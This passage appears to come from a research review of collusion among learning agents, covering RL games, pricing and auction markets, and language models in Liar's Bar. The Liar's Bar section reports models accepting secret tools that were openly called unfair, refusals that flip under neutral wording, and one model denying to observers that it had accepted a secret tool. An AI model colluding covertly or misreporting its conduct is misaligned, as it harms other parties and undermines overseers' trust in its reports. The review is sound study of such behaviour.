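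A researcher who finds no collusion in a test game should run the same learner with a partner that reliably cooperates. If the learner still earns no more than the benchmark, the training method may be too weak for the game. If it earns more, the problem is in how two learners form the alliance together, and changing the training setup might fix it.

### Contracts

To remove the need for trust, Hughes and colleagues added a channel for contracts. It works as follows at each step of the game:

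1. Every player either makes an offer or declines to. An offer names a partner, an action for that partner, and an action that the player itself promises to take.
2. If two players' offers describe the same deal, the deal becomes a contract.
3. The environment blocks all other actions for these two players, so they have to do what they promised.
4. At the next step, the agents observe the offers from the previous one.

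The same network chooses the agent's moves and its offers. It learns only from the payoffs of Gifting, with no extra reward for signing contracts. Hughes and colleagues first trained two agents that could sign contracts alongside one that could not. The two consistently formed an alliance and shared the payoff, and the third got nothing. When all three could sign contracts, rewards fluctuated as the agents competed for partners. The agents discarded fewer chips and signed more contracts as training went on. In 50 games played after training, players who signed more contracts tended to collect more chips.

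Binding contracts resolve the dilemma by making betrayal impossible. In a second version, players could break their promises, but an agent that did not carry out the promised action within six steps lost 1 point, equal to the whole payoff of the game. Betraying an ally can raise an agent's payoff by at most 1/2, from a two-way draw to an outright win, so an agent loses more than it gains by breaking a contract.

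Training agents to sign such contracts was difficult. Early in training, agents act almost at random and break most of their contracts. They learn that signing leads to penalties and stop making offers before they are competent enough to keep a promise. Hughes and colleagues got around this by picking a random contract for two agents that did not already have one and making each agent propose it with a probability of at least 0.5. They evaluated the agents in separate games without this interference.

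At first the agents signed contracts to discard, and all three drew. Later they discovered contracts to exchange gifts, and typically two players got 1/2 each while the third got nothing. They still gave fewer chips than under binding contracts. Hughes and colleagues suggest that this was because agents sometimes broke their promises, so some of the original fear and greed remained.

These experiments provide the condition required earlier, in which the designer builds in collusion. They show that agents can gain by colluding in this game, but not that they would collude without such help. The penalty also changes the game. Nobody receives the point that a contract-breaker loses, so payoffs no longer add up to a constant when an agent breaks a contract. Researchers should therefore report game payoffs and penalties separately.

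### A shared prize

Goodman (2018), in *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels*, removed the temptation to betray by making two learning agents share their winnings. The agents played in a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which every pair of players meets for one match of several bouts. In each bout, both players choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The player with the highest total wins all the players' points, and the rest get nothing. If either of the two agents wins, they split the prize equally.

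The learners' opponents follow five fixed strategies. One always cooperates and another always defects. Tit-for-tat copies its opponent's last move, while tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row. The fifth cooperates until its opponent defects, then defects for the rest of the match. Players cannot send messages, see who their opponent is or watch matches between others, so the two learners have to recognise each other from their moves.

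Goodman used Q-learning with a table in which each state is the full history of the current match. A match of six bouts has 1,365 histories after which an agent has to choose a move, few enough for the agents to explore almost all of them. The two learners took turns updating their tables, each for 300 tournaments while the other's table stayed fixed. Each therefore learned against a partner whose policy was fixed apart from occasional random moves.

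Even a single learner could win this tournament by defecting in the last bout, so Goodman made the problem harder by deducting 3 points per opponent from the learners' scores. Teams still found winning strategies when matches were longer than five bouts, and these all followed the same pattern. One agent, which Goodman calls the master, defects in the first bout and cooperates in the second. The other, the servant, cooperates in the first bout. Once the servant has seen the master's two moves, it cooperates for the rest of the match while the master defects. In a match of six bouts, this can earn the master 28 of a possible 30 points, compared with 18 if both always cooperated. Against other opponents, the servant defects often enough to keep them from winning.

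Agents from different training runs could often use their opening moves to recognise each other without further training. For 85% of 20 separate runs, Goodman found at least one combination of master and servant that won the tournament. The opening code is similar across runs because the same moves also affect the score against the five fixed opponents, some of which respond badly to an early defection. Researchers therefore cannot assume that agents are unable to collude just because they have never trained together.

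Goodman's teams often switched between winning and losing as training continued, so a team tested at one point in training could be doing either. The prize includes the opponents' points, so a team that is ahead can earn more by letting its opponents score, as long as none of them overtakes the master. The most profitable strategies are therefore close to losing ones.

Unlike the Gifting learners, these agents had a common reward, fixed opponents and a partner that changed only at intervals. Goodman did not test these aids separately, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Shmakov and colleagues offer weak evidence that fixed opponents help in general. They trained agents for a four-player version of Tron, where players try to make their opponents crash into walls. The best agents in a tournament of 25,000 games had trained against simple hand-coded opponents rather than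 copies of themselves, but Shmakov and colleagues call this analysis preliminary.

### Secret tools in Liar's Bar

Zeng and Rudzicz tested whether language models, with no additional training for the game, would accept a private advantage. The models played Liar's Bar, a bluffing game for four players. Each round has a target card, such as the king. On its turn, a player places one to three cards face down and claims that they all match the target. Only the next player may challenge the claim. A player that loses a challenge pulls the trigger of a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers, and is out of the game if the revolver fires.

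The researchers offered one model a tool to share with a partner, either a private message channel or strategic hints. If the model accepted, it chose a partner, which was then invited too, and the tool became active only if both accepted. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of the 12 models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused.

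These refusals depended on the wording. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the channel without calling it unfair, Qwen2.5-72B accepted it 58% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 every time. Some newer models showed a similar pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the channel in 6% of trials when the offer called it unfair and in 100% under neutral wording, while Claude Sonnet 5's acceptance rose from 0% to 100%. A model's refusal of the openly unfair offer was therefore poor evidence that it would refuse the same channel described differently.

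The number of alliances can also understate how readily the models collude. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret hints, but it usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, which always declined, so only 3% of these offers led to an active alliance. Researchers cannot rely on asking the models afterwards. In a follow-up test, Claude Sonnet 5 denied having accepted a secret tool whenever the observer could see only its public report.

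Zeng and Rudzicz measured the effect on play in sequences of 50 games with four smaller models. Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B formed the colluding pair, and the tool became available at game 20. With the private channel, the pair's rate of challenging other players fell from 97.6% to 30.7%. About 80% of their messages shared information about their cards, and 74% contained a promise not to challenge each other. The rules did not enforce these promises. The table shows the mean score per game.

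| Players | Games 1–19 | Games 20–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair, channel from game 20 | 10.33 | 31.80 |
| Same two models, no tools | 8.36 | 8.65 |
| Outsiders, channel from game 20 | 2.99 | 3.06 |
| Same outsiders, no tools | 3.90 | 3.89 |

Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that this meets the definition of weak collusion, because the outsiders scored 3.06 in the later games with the channel and 3.89 without it. But the outsiders in the channel runs were already behind before the channel became available, and their scores did not fall afterwards. The evidence that anybody lost is therefore weak, although the pair clearly gained.

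Some of the pair's gain may also have come from challenging less often, because Liar's Bar is not zero-sum. A player earns 2 points for letting an honest play pass and loses 1 for challenging one, so models that challenged almost everything were needlessly losing points. A further condition in which the same two models were publicly advised to challenge less, with no private channel, would show how much of the gain came from this change.

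Zeng and Rudzicz found almost the opposite in Cleanup, a second game in which players collect apples, clean a river so that more apples grow, and can freeze their neighbours for a few steps. After a pair gained a private channel, the outsiders' mean score fell from 5.54 to 0.32. The pair's own score fell slightly, from 6.79 to 5.87, close to the 5.96 that the same two models scored in the later games without tools. The outsiders were clearly harmed, but it is doubtful that the pair gained. In both games there is a wide gap between the pair's score and the outsiders', but identifying weak collusion requires comparing each side's score with its own baseline.

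The language models had advantages over the Gifting learners. They could already negotiate in words, they had a private channel, and the offer suggested forming an alliance. Those that received hints were also told not to challenge their partner. Because nobody trained the models on the game's rewards, the experiment cannot show whether the models would keep their promises if they had repeated opportunities to profit from breaking them.

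### Reciprocity without contracts

Hughes and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning cannot create from scratch the reciprocity that alliances need. Their evidence comes from independent learners trained by policy gradients, and later work has tried other training methods.

*Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) studied opponent shaping, in which an agent accounts for how its actions will change what the other players learn. In four environments with three to five players, groups with such agents reached better collective outcomes than ordinary learners did, although the advantage shrank when there were many players. The study measured the total welfare of all players. That total is fixed in a zero-sum game, so it would not detect an alliance against an outsider.

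*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) came closer to studying how alliances form. In each training episode, Baker divided the agents into random groups whose members shared some of their rewards. The amount of sharing varied, and each agent received only uncertain information about who shared with whom. Under this uncertainty, an agent can benefit from observing how others behave and responding in kind. For the tests, Baker removed all sharing, so each agent received only its own reward.

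In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents with ordinary selfish training ended up always defecting. Baker's agents learned to cooperate with copies of themselves, but they defected more against a player that always defected than against one that always cooperated. In a three-player version, two of the agents played each round while all three watched. An agent that sat out until the last round usually based its choice on how its opponent had treated others. The agents reciprocated less reliably in a harder test, where an agent had to distinguish an established partner from a constant defector.

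Baker reports that the same training also led agents to form teams without contracts, even though they could gain in the short term by betraying a teammate. This is evidence against the claim that learning agents always need an enforcement mechanism. But partly shared rewards helped the agents during training, and the way rewards were shared mattered. In the two-player game, reciprocity never emerged when agents in a group shared rewards equally and knew exactly who their partners were. Agents that cooperate in a selfish test game may therefore have learned to do so under different rewards, and a researcher needs to know their training history before attributing an alliance to the test's payoffs.

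## Training runs in three-player rock-paper-scissors

Independent learners in the Gifting game formed alliances only when Hughes and colleagues gave them contracts or a partner that reliably returned gifts. Schlechtinger and colleagues report that deep Q-networks colluded in rock-paper-scissors without such help. They also trained pairs whose members could communicate and pairs rewarded for the third player's losses. Both kinds of pair gained a temporary advantage. Schlechtinger's doctoral dissertation, *Investigating, Predicting, and Mitigating Collusive Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Pricing AIs* (2024), describes the same experiment with additional figures and defends the claim of collusion at greater length.

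The payoffs of this game are fully known, so many of the claims about the experiment can be checked by calculation. The early advantage of the pairs is consistent with the calculations, although it may not always have been collusion. The claim that three unaided agents colluded fails this check.

### Design of the experiment

Earlier market simulations had produced high prices, but Schlechtinger and colleagues argue that nobody had studied how to spot where collusion begins, or whether some competitors can collude to displace another. They chose rock-paper-scissors because every outcome directly produces an unambiguous reward, the agents have only three moves, and each round is zero-sum. They also hoped that its known equilibrium would help the agents learn, and that its small size would make the networks' choices easier to understand.

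They also give the reason that no agent can profit in this game without communicating with another, but this is true only if the opponents play well. An agent earns 2 points a round without communicating if both rivals keep playing the move that loses to its own, and this happened during training.

Each agent is a deep Q-network that takes the history of play as input. Three digits represent each move, one of them a 1 and the others 0. The input layer has 8,100 neurons, the product of 300 steps, 3 players, 3 possible moves and 3 time steps. The paper also gives the length of the history as 100 games, so how far back the agents could see is uncertain. Two hidden layers of 2,700 and 9 neurons follow, and three outputs estimate the long-run reward of rock, paper and scissors. The network has about 22 million weights, while a training run has 30,000 rounds.

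The agents store past rounds and train on random batches of them, a technique called experience replay. A second copy of the network, updated less often, estimates the value of the next state, so the training target does not shift with every update to the main network. The agents do not discount future rewards (δ = 1).

Schlechtinger and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. They kept the rates low to keep the agents from settling too quickly on repeating one move. Each condition had 10 runs per learning rate, and each run had 100 episodes of 300 rounds, which makes 900,000 rounds per condition. For the two conditions with a designated pair, they added runs in which the outsider played at random.

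| Condition | Help for the pair | Runs with a learning outsider | Runs with a random outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | None; no designated pair | 30 | None |
| Message | One member tells the other its move before the other chooses | 30 | 15 |
| Changed reward | Both members earn reward when the outsider fails to win | 30 | 15 |

### Three agents without help

In the no-help condition, Schlechtinger and colleagues divide training into three stages. At first the agents are exploring, so they play more or less at random. From about episode 5, one agent does better than the others because of a lucky choice of move. The agents tend to repeat a single move in this stage, even a bad one, because they have only a short and mostly random history to learn from. From about episode 40, play becomes more varied and the average reward per episode settles at zero.

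This last stage, which the paper calls collusive, takes two forms. In some runs, one agent repeats a single move with occasional deviations, while the other two mostly alternate between a pair of moves that changes over time. In other runs, play looks random but contains patterns. For example, one agent alternated between rock and scissors early in an episode and between scissors and paper towards the end.

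An average reward of zero is not evidence of collusion, because zero is also the competitive benchmark. The three rewards add up to zero in every round, and each agent is equally likely to win because the agents are built alike and none has a special role. Each agent's reward, averaged over enough runs, would therefore approach zero even if every run had a clear winner and a clear loser.

The three players also cannot all gain by colluding, because the game has no buyers to pay for it. When every player earns zero, no one is profiting at another's expense. For the same reason, the agents can be using the middle stage to agree on patterns that raise their joint reward, as the paper suggests they might, only if two of them do so against the third. *By Fair Means or Foul*, a later paper by Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, avoids this problem by simulating a market.

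The spread of the scores would have been more informative than their average. When all three players choose at random, an agent's payoff in one round has a variance of 5/6, so its total over 300 rounds has a standard deviation of about 16 points. Agents that tied in every round would all score 0. If one agent exploited the others, the totals would be much further apart.

### Whether the agents gave up wins to keep ties

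Schlechtinger replies, without relying on average reward, that each agent learns it can do no better in the long run than the equilibrium payoff and therefore aims for ties. When agent 1 followed a recognisable pattern for several rounds, agents 0 and 2 could have exploited it but did not. On this account, they had learned that taking a short-term win would increase the variance of their rewards and might provoke countermeasures.

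The variance explanation does not fit the learning method, which gives the agent no reason to avoid variance. A deep Q-network estimates expected total reward, so two policies with the same average get the same estimate however much their results fluctuate. Countermeasures are a better explanation because they would lower the agent's later rewards, which, with δ = 1, count as much as the current one.

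Schlechtinger prints sample rounds from each stage, six from the start of an episode and seven from the end. The second-stage sample shows how badly the agents could play. In 12 of the 13 rounds, agent 1 played scissors and both others played paper, so agent 1 earned 2 points and the others lost 1 each. Either losing agent could have earned ½ by switching to scissors. In the remaining round, agent 0 switched, probably because it was exploring, and earned ½, but it then went back to paper.

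If the agents had learned to keep ties by the third stage, ties should be common there. Of the 26 printed rounds from this stage, 10 are ties, with 4 in one sample and 6 in the other. Random play ties in a third of all rounds, which would be 8.7 of the 26, so the difference is well within chance. Three agents that had learned to keep ties could have tied every round by all repeating rock.

In one of the two samples from this stage, agent 1 played scissors in all 13 rounds. The other two agents took some advantage of this obvious pattern. At least one of them beat agent 1 in 7 rounds, while agent 1 won 2 and the rest were ties. But they chose paper in 8 of their 26 moves, although rock would always have earned more. In the other sample, agent 2 lost all 7 rounds that did not end in a tie. Samples this short prove little, and Schlechtinger may have had other sequences in mind, but the agents'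 play in these two looks more like imperfect attempts to win than like restraint.

Three Q-learning agents with limited memory will play in repeating patterns when they are not exploring, whether or not they collude. Each agent plays a fixed move after each history, so the three must eventually return to a history they have already seen. They then repeat the same cycle of moves until further learning changes their policies.

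Selfish learning can also prevent agents from settling into stable play. In *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation*, Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield modelled agents that remember how much reward each move has brought and choose the more rewarding moves more often. When two such agents with perfect memory played zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, their choice probabilities moved chaotically and never settled. If old rewards faded from memory, the probabilities could fall into regular cycles or remain chaotic. The probabilities in this model change slowly over many rounds, so it does not directly explain a deep Q-network that alternates from one round to the next. But because these agents pursued only their own rewards, play that is regular or stays away from the equilibrium is not enough to infer cooperation.

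Two measurements would settle most of the disagreement. The simpler one is a count of ties over whole episodes late in training. Random play gives about 100 ties in 300 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 8. Agents that deliberately keep ties should tie clearly more often than that within a single episode, and the reply fails if they do not.

The other measurement tests whether giving up a win is worthwhile. A researcher would switch off learning and exploration, wait for a round in which one agent could have won but did not, and replay the game from there with the winning move instead. Nothing in the replay is random, so the agent's total from that round on can be compared exactly with its original total. If the others' responses make the agent lose more than it gained by winning, it had good reason to hold back, and the others' policies deter exploitation. If its total rises, the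 agent missed a profitable move.

Schlechtinger and colleagues hope that the stages could help a monitoring system detect collusion early. That would work only if the stages were absent when agents are not colluding, but the experiment had no condition in which collusion was impossible. One deep Q-network playing against two random players would provide such a condition. If that agent also moved from random play to a repeated move and then to patterns, the stages would be a sign of learning rather than collusion, and a monitoring system based on them would flag any new pricing program.

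### A pair with a message

In the message condition, one member of the pair chooses its move first, and the other receives this move as an extra input. The input is only a number, and the receiving network has to learn how to use it. Schlechtinger and colleagues wanted the pair to learn to choose different moves, because the outsider can then never win alone and collect 2 points.

The pair learned this within a few episodes. From about episode 5, its members earned more on average than the outsider, and for the next 30 episodes the outsider rarely won alone. After about episode 45, average rewards returned to zero.

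Whether this was collusion depends on how the receiver used the message. The paper describes no change to the rewards in this condition, so each member was presumably still playing for itself. If the sender announces rock and the outsider plays at random, the receiver averages 5/6 of a point per round with paper, −1/6 with rock and −2/3 with scissors. A selfish receiver therefore does best by always beating its partner. Over an episode it would gain 250 points on average, while the sender would lose 200 and the outsider 50.

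A receiver that behaves like this never repeats the sender's move, and the pair's average is higher than the outsider's. This fits the paper's description of successful collusion, even though the main victim is the sender, the supposed accomplice. Weak collusion requires both members to gain, so about half the time the receiver would have to choose the move that loses to the sender's. Counting how often the receiver beat the sender and how often it lost to the sender would show whether the two were allies.

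The outsider's mistakes probably also contributed to the early lead. Schlechtinger and colleagues found that the pair's advantage in the first 40 episodes was smaller against a random outsider than against a learning one. A random outsider loses at most 50 points per episode on average, but one that repeats a single move can lose 300, and agents tended to do this in these episodes. The pair can take those points without coordinating, because each member does best by playing the move that beats the outsider's.

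The reason the advantage faded is less clear. Schlechtinger and colleagues say they could have prolonged it, for example by varying the learning rate, but chose to let rewards return to zero because this resembles a real market. Two firms that try to drive out a third have to cut their prices, and they can cut them only so far before they damage themselves. Colluding in the game does the pair no such damage. A pair with a private message can take 50 points per episode from any outsider for as long as the game lasts, however well the outsider plays, so when the pair's average fell to zero, it had stopped using a strategy that was still available.

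A learning outsider may have learned to exploit the pair's moves once they became predictable. Consistent with this, the pair did slightly better in the later episodes against a random outsider, which cannot learn. If the receiver kept beating the sender, the sender also had little incentive to maintain the arrangement.

### A pair rewarded for the outsider's failures

In the changed-reward condition, the members of the pair exchange no messages but no longer have separate interests. Schlechtinger and colleagues first set each member's reward to the negative of the outsider's. To reduce noise, they then simplified it to 1 when the outsider loses or ties and −1 when the outsider wins.

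The results resemble those of the message condition. The pair's game score rose above the outsider's after about 5 episodes, its lead was clearest between episodes 20 and 40, and average scores then returned to zero. The paper describes this as an implicit collusion policy, but the researchers had built hostility to the outsider into the reward. The condition is therefore only a check that the networks can work against a third player.

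The simplified reward also gives the pair as much for a tie as for a loss by the outsider. If all three players tied in every round, the pair would receive the highest possible reward even though the outsider lost nothing. The return to zero was therefore not necessarily a failure in terms of the pair's reward.

A more serious problem is that the simplification may have removed what the pair was supposed to learn from. Whatever two moves the pair makes, one of the outsider's three moves wins, one ties and one loses:

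| The pair's moves | Outsider plays rock | Outsider plays paper | Outsider plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock and rock | 0 | +2 | −1 |
| Rock and paper | −1 | +½ | 0 |

The other combinations follow the same scheme. The pair's whole advantage over a random outsider comes from choosing different moves, which reduces the outsider's win from 2 points to ½. But the simplified reward is the same for a large win and a small one, and the paper's wording leaves unclear whether the −1 applies to both or only when the outsider wins alone. If it applies to both, a pair facing a random outsider averages 1/3 per round whatever it does and has nothing to learn. If it applies only when the outsider wins alone, the pair is rewarded directly for avoiding matching moves.

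Against a random outsider, the pair's policy was less effective overall, but Schlechtinger and colleagues mention a few runs in which the pair kept its advantage. In those runs, agent 1 repeated the same move from episode 22 onward, and agent 0 played the move that loses to it. On average, such a pair takes the full 50 points per episode from a random outsider. However, two agents stuck on arbitrary moves would also end up with different ones two times out of three, so a few successful runs would be expected even if the agents had learned nothing from the reward.

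If the outsider was learning in any of these runs, those runs are better evidence about the outsider than about the pair, because the outsider could have earned ½ in every round by copying agent 1.

### The outsider's win rate

For both conditions with a designated pair, Schlechtinger reports the outsider's median win rate in blocks of 20 episodes.

| Episodes | Message, learning outsider | Message, random outsider | Changed reward, learning outsider | Changed reward, random outsider |
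|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20–40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40–60 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 60–80 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 80–100 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The meaning of these figures depends on what counts as a win. If a win is a round that the outsider wins alone, an outsider would win 1/9 of rounds, or about 0.11, when all three players choose at random. A rate of 0.1 would then mean that a learning outsider did about as well late in training as if nobody had colluded. A random outsider wins alone in a third of the rounds in which the pair's moves match, so a rate of 0.06 would mean that the pair matched in 18% of rounds and still took about 23 points per episode. On this reading, the pair's advantage disappeared against a learner but only shrank against a random player.

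The win rates could also be the share of runs in which the outsider won a given episode, which fits the numbers at least as well. There were 30 runs with a learning outsider and 15 with a random one. Three runs out of 30 is 0.1, one out of 15 is 0.067, and half of that is 0.033, which would match the reported figures if they were cut off after two decimals. Three equally strong players would each win about a third of the episodes, so an outsider that won only a tenth of them would still be far behind. This is hard to reconcile with average rewards of zero, unless the outsider's rare wins were large. The raw scores of each agent in each run would show which reading is correct. Without them, the win rates cannot confirm that the pair's advantage disappeared.

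### Concerted practice

*How algorithms work and play together* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2021) also uses the game to examine a question of competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between competitors and concerted practices, in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. A firm may still observe its rivals and adapt to them independently. The researchers leave open whether the three unaided agents were engaged in a concerted practice or adapting independently. In favour of a concerted practice, they argue that the agents could anticipate each other's moves with more certainty than observation alone would give, and that algorithms may not need the minimal contact through which people come to trust each other. But a concerted practice requires a meeting of wills followed by matching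 conduct. A learning algorithm has no will in this sense, and the researchers could not identify any move at which coordination began. They suggest that courts could treat the coordination and the conduct as simultaneous, or presume one of them without identifying it separately. These proposals may be useful for pricing programs that demonstrably coordinate, but the rock-paper-scissors agents are a poor test case because their play can be explained without any coordination.

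## Training runs in pricing and bidding games with few actions

In the other main family of test games, all the sellers can gain at the buyers' expense, and the buyers are only a formula that calculates sales from prices.

The formula used by Calvano and colleagues has become a standard in this research. Each seller i offers a product of quality a at a unit cost c. If it charges pᵢ, the share of potential buyers who choose its product is

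qᵢ = exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) / [ Σⱼ exp((a − pⱼ)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ) ]

where the sum runs over all sellers, a₀ is the value of buying nothing, and μ measures how much the products differ. When μ is small, most buyers switch to a slightly cheaper product. Economists call this logit demand. The seller's profit is (pᵢ − c)qᵢ. In the baseline market, two sellers compete with a = 2, c = 1, a₀ = 0 and μ = 1/4.

### A market with two prices

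With these numbers, the equilibrium price for a single round is 1.47, and the sellers' joint profit is highest when both charge 1.93. Suppose the sellers can charge only these two prices. The table gives each seller's profit per round, calculated from the formula for a market of 100 potential buyers, with seller 1's profit first.

| | Seller 2 charges 1.47 | Seller 2 charges 1.93 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 charges 1.47 | 22.3, 22.3 | 36.8, 11.8 |
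| Seller 1 charges 1.93 | 11.8, 36.8 | 33.7, 33.7 |

This game is a prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier two-price example. About 94 of the 100 buyers purchase when both prices are low, but only 73 do when both are high, so high prices make some buyers pay more and others go without.

A seller that undercuts gains about 3 in that round. If the rival then charges the low price forever, the undercutter loses about 11.5 in every later round, so the threat deters undercutting when the discount factor δ is at least 0.21. With more prices to choose from, the seller's best reply to 1.93 is 1.66, which earns 41.2 and raises the one-round gain to 7.4, so the same threat works only when δ is at least 0.39. Restricting the sellers to two prices therefore makes collusion easier to sustain for the same buyers.

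### Fifteen prices and tabular Q-learning

Calvano and colleagues gave the sellers 15 equally spaced prices, from 1.43, just below the competitive price, to 1.97, just above the full-cartel price. Each seller's state is the pair of prices from the previous round, so there are 225 states and each seller's table has 3,375 entries. Each entry starts at the value its price would have against a rival that chooses prices at random. The discount factor is 0.95.

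The probability of exploring in period t is e^(−βt), so the sellers begin by choosing at random and gradually stop. With the value of β in the main experiment, this probability is still 67% after 100,000 periods and falls to about 2% after a million. Training ends when neither seller's preferred price has changed in any state for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions reached this point, typically after 400,000 to several million periods.

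To compare profits across markets, Calvano and colleagues used the collusion index

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π̄ is the average profit per seller after training, πᴺ the profit in the one-round equilibrium and πᴹ the profit per seller under a full cartel. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and β, and the index always lay between about 0.70 and 0.90. In the main experiment it averaged 0.85 over 1,000 sessions, which is a profit of 32.0 on the scale of the table above. Calculation from the formula shows that two sellers choosing at random from the 15 prices would score about 0.5, so learning accounts for less of the index than its distance from 0 suggests.

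The two sellers settled on the same constant price in 28% of sessions, and each settled on a different constant price in 37%. In the rest, prices cycled, usually between two pairs of prices. In about half of all sessions, each seller's policy was a best reply to the other's along the path of prices they charged, and on average a seller fell short of its best reply by 0.2%. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other usually punished it.

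The price grid limits the precision of the index because it does not include the exact competitive price. Two sellers score −0.02 if both charge the nearest price below it and 0.12 if both charge the nearest price above it. A small positive index can therefore be a rounding effect. The index fell to 0.16 when δ was 0.35, and sellers without memory scored only slightly more than rounding would produce.

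Calvano and colleagues also tested unequal costs and random demand. When one seller's unit cost fell from 1 to 0.25, the index dropped to 0.71, and the less efficient seller received a disproportionate share of the gain. Random shifts in demand lowered the index to 0.80 or 0.70, depending on their size.

Other researchers have varied the order of moves or what sellers choose. Klein (2021) found collusion among Q-learning agents that take turns setting prices. Each price stands for two periods, and a seller reacts only to its rival's current price. Calvano and colleagues object that real pricing software can change prices very quickly, and that committing to a price may help sellers coordinate. In quantity-setting games, firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. Waltman and Kaymak (2008) found that Q-learning agents in such a game produced less than in the one-round equilibrium,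 but short-sighted agents without memory, which could not have punished rivals, produced even less.

### A public auction with two bids

Most learners in a simpler game failed to collude. Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game*, modelled a public authority that awards a contract to the lowest bidder. Each bidder offers either a fair price b or a collusive price αb, with α between 1 and 2. If n equally strong bidders take part, the payoffs are as follows:

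| Own bid | All others bid high | Some others bid fair | All others bid fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | b | b divided equally among the fair bidders | b/n |
| High | αb/n | 0 | 0 |

With two bidders, a contract worth 1 and α = 1.5, the fair price is 0.5. Each bidder gets 0.25 if both bid fair and 0.375 if both bid high, while a lone fair bidder gets 0.5 and its rival gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as in the two-price market. A permanent return to fair bids deters undercutting when δ is at least (n − α)/(n − 1). For α = 1.5, the minimum δ is 0.5 with two bidders and 0.875 with five.

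Sadoune and colleagues trained five kinds of learner, always against others of the same kind. Three were bandit algorithms, which keep an average payoff for each bid and ignore what rivals have done:

- Epsilon-greedy usually picks the bid with the best average and sometimes picks at random.
- Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each bid from a probability distribution and picks the higher.
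- UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to bids it has tried less often and picks the higher total.

The other two used neural networks. D3QN is a variant of the deep Q-network, and MAPPO is a policy gradient method that limits how far the policy can change in each update. The table shows how often all bidders made the same bid. The first row is a calculation for comparison.

| Learner | Two bidders, both fair | Two bidders, both high | Five bidders, all fair | Five bidders, all high |
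|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| MAPPO | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| D3QN | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| UCB | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

Sadoune and colleagues did not measure collusive profit, but it can be calculated from these frequencies. Unless everyone bids high, the bidders receive a total of b, the same as under competition. The collusion index therefore equals the share of auctions in which all bid high. With two bidders, every learner except UCB scored below 0.25, the score that random choice would get.

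When some bidders bid high and others bid fair, the buyer pays no more than the fair price. The bidders only divide the contract differently, so one bidder's gain is another's loss. Sadoune and colleagues suggest that these mixed outcomes could be a rotation scheme that pays more than constant fair bidding, but the group as a whole can't earn more this way.

Much of the remaining high bidding looks like exploration or chance. The paper's appendix gives an exploration rate of 30%. Two epsilon-greedy bidders that always preferred the fair price but chose at random in 30% of auctions would both bid fair 72% of the time and both bid high 2% of the time, which is almost exactly what the trained pair did. The D3QN figures match two bidders that each independently bid high 40% of the time.

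UCB is the exception because its choices involve no randomness. Two identical copies with the same experience make the same bid, so they almost never learn what one would earn by undercutting alone. Each copy compares payoffs of αb/n and b/n, and so favors the high bid. Sadoune and colleagues also attribute the result to this symmetry. Giving each copy a different history before training could test this explanation. If high bidding then disappeared, it would have depended on the copies bidding identically.

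From these results, Sadoune and colleagues conclude that the lowest-price rule generally resists tacit coordination unless somebody engineers it. But their learners had little means of sustaining coordination. The bandits had no memory of rivals' bids, and the neural networks received running averages of past play instead of the last round's bids. After 1,000 auctions, a single undercut changes a rival's recorded bidding frequency by at most 0.001, so the undercut is very hard to detect and punish. The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market, by contrast, saw every price cut immediately. To test the auction rule itself, a researcher would have to show the bidders the previous round's bids.

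The paper also tested bidders of unequal strength. The results changed little with two bidders, but with five, the share of auctions in which all UCB bidders bid high fell from 0.43 to 0.08. It is unclear how unequal these five bidders were, because the paper gives the standard deviation of their market shares as 0.5, and five shares that add up to 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.45. Large inequality can remove the dilemma. At α = 1.5, for example, a bidder with a share of 0.7 earns more when all bid high than by undercutting.

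### The Mannheim market simulation

In *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024), Schlechtinger and colleagues at the University of Mannheim followed their rock-paper-scissors experiment with a larger market. Three or five sellers with a unit cost of 1 set prices in episodes of 365 rounds. A lone seller would earn its maximum profit of 25 per round at a price of 1.50. The researchers took 1.01 as the competitive price.

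In one version of the market, all buyers go to the cheapest seller. In another, they spread across sellers in proportion to 2 − p, where p is the seller's price, so a seller that charges more keeps some customers. A third version mixes the two rules equally. The learners were deep Q-networks and PPO, the single-agent method that MAPPO builds on. In 60 runs the sellers could see all prices, and in another 30 they saw only their own.

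Prices ended above 1.01 in every version and averaged above 1.50. Schlechtinger and colleagues report an average index above 1, and profits were higher with PPO than with deep Q-networks. Prices were no lower with five sellers than with three. Hiding rivals' prices changed little. The researchers consider this one of their most notable findings and suggest that sellers can infer enough about rivals from their own profits.

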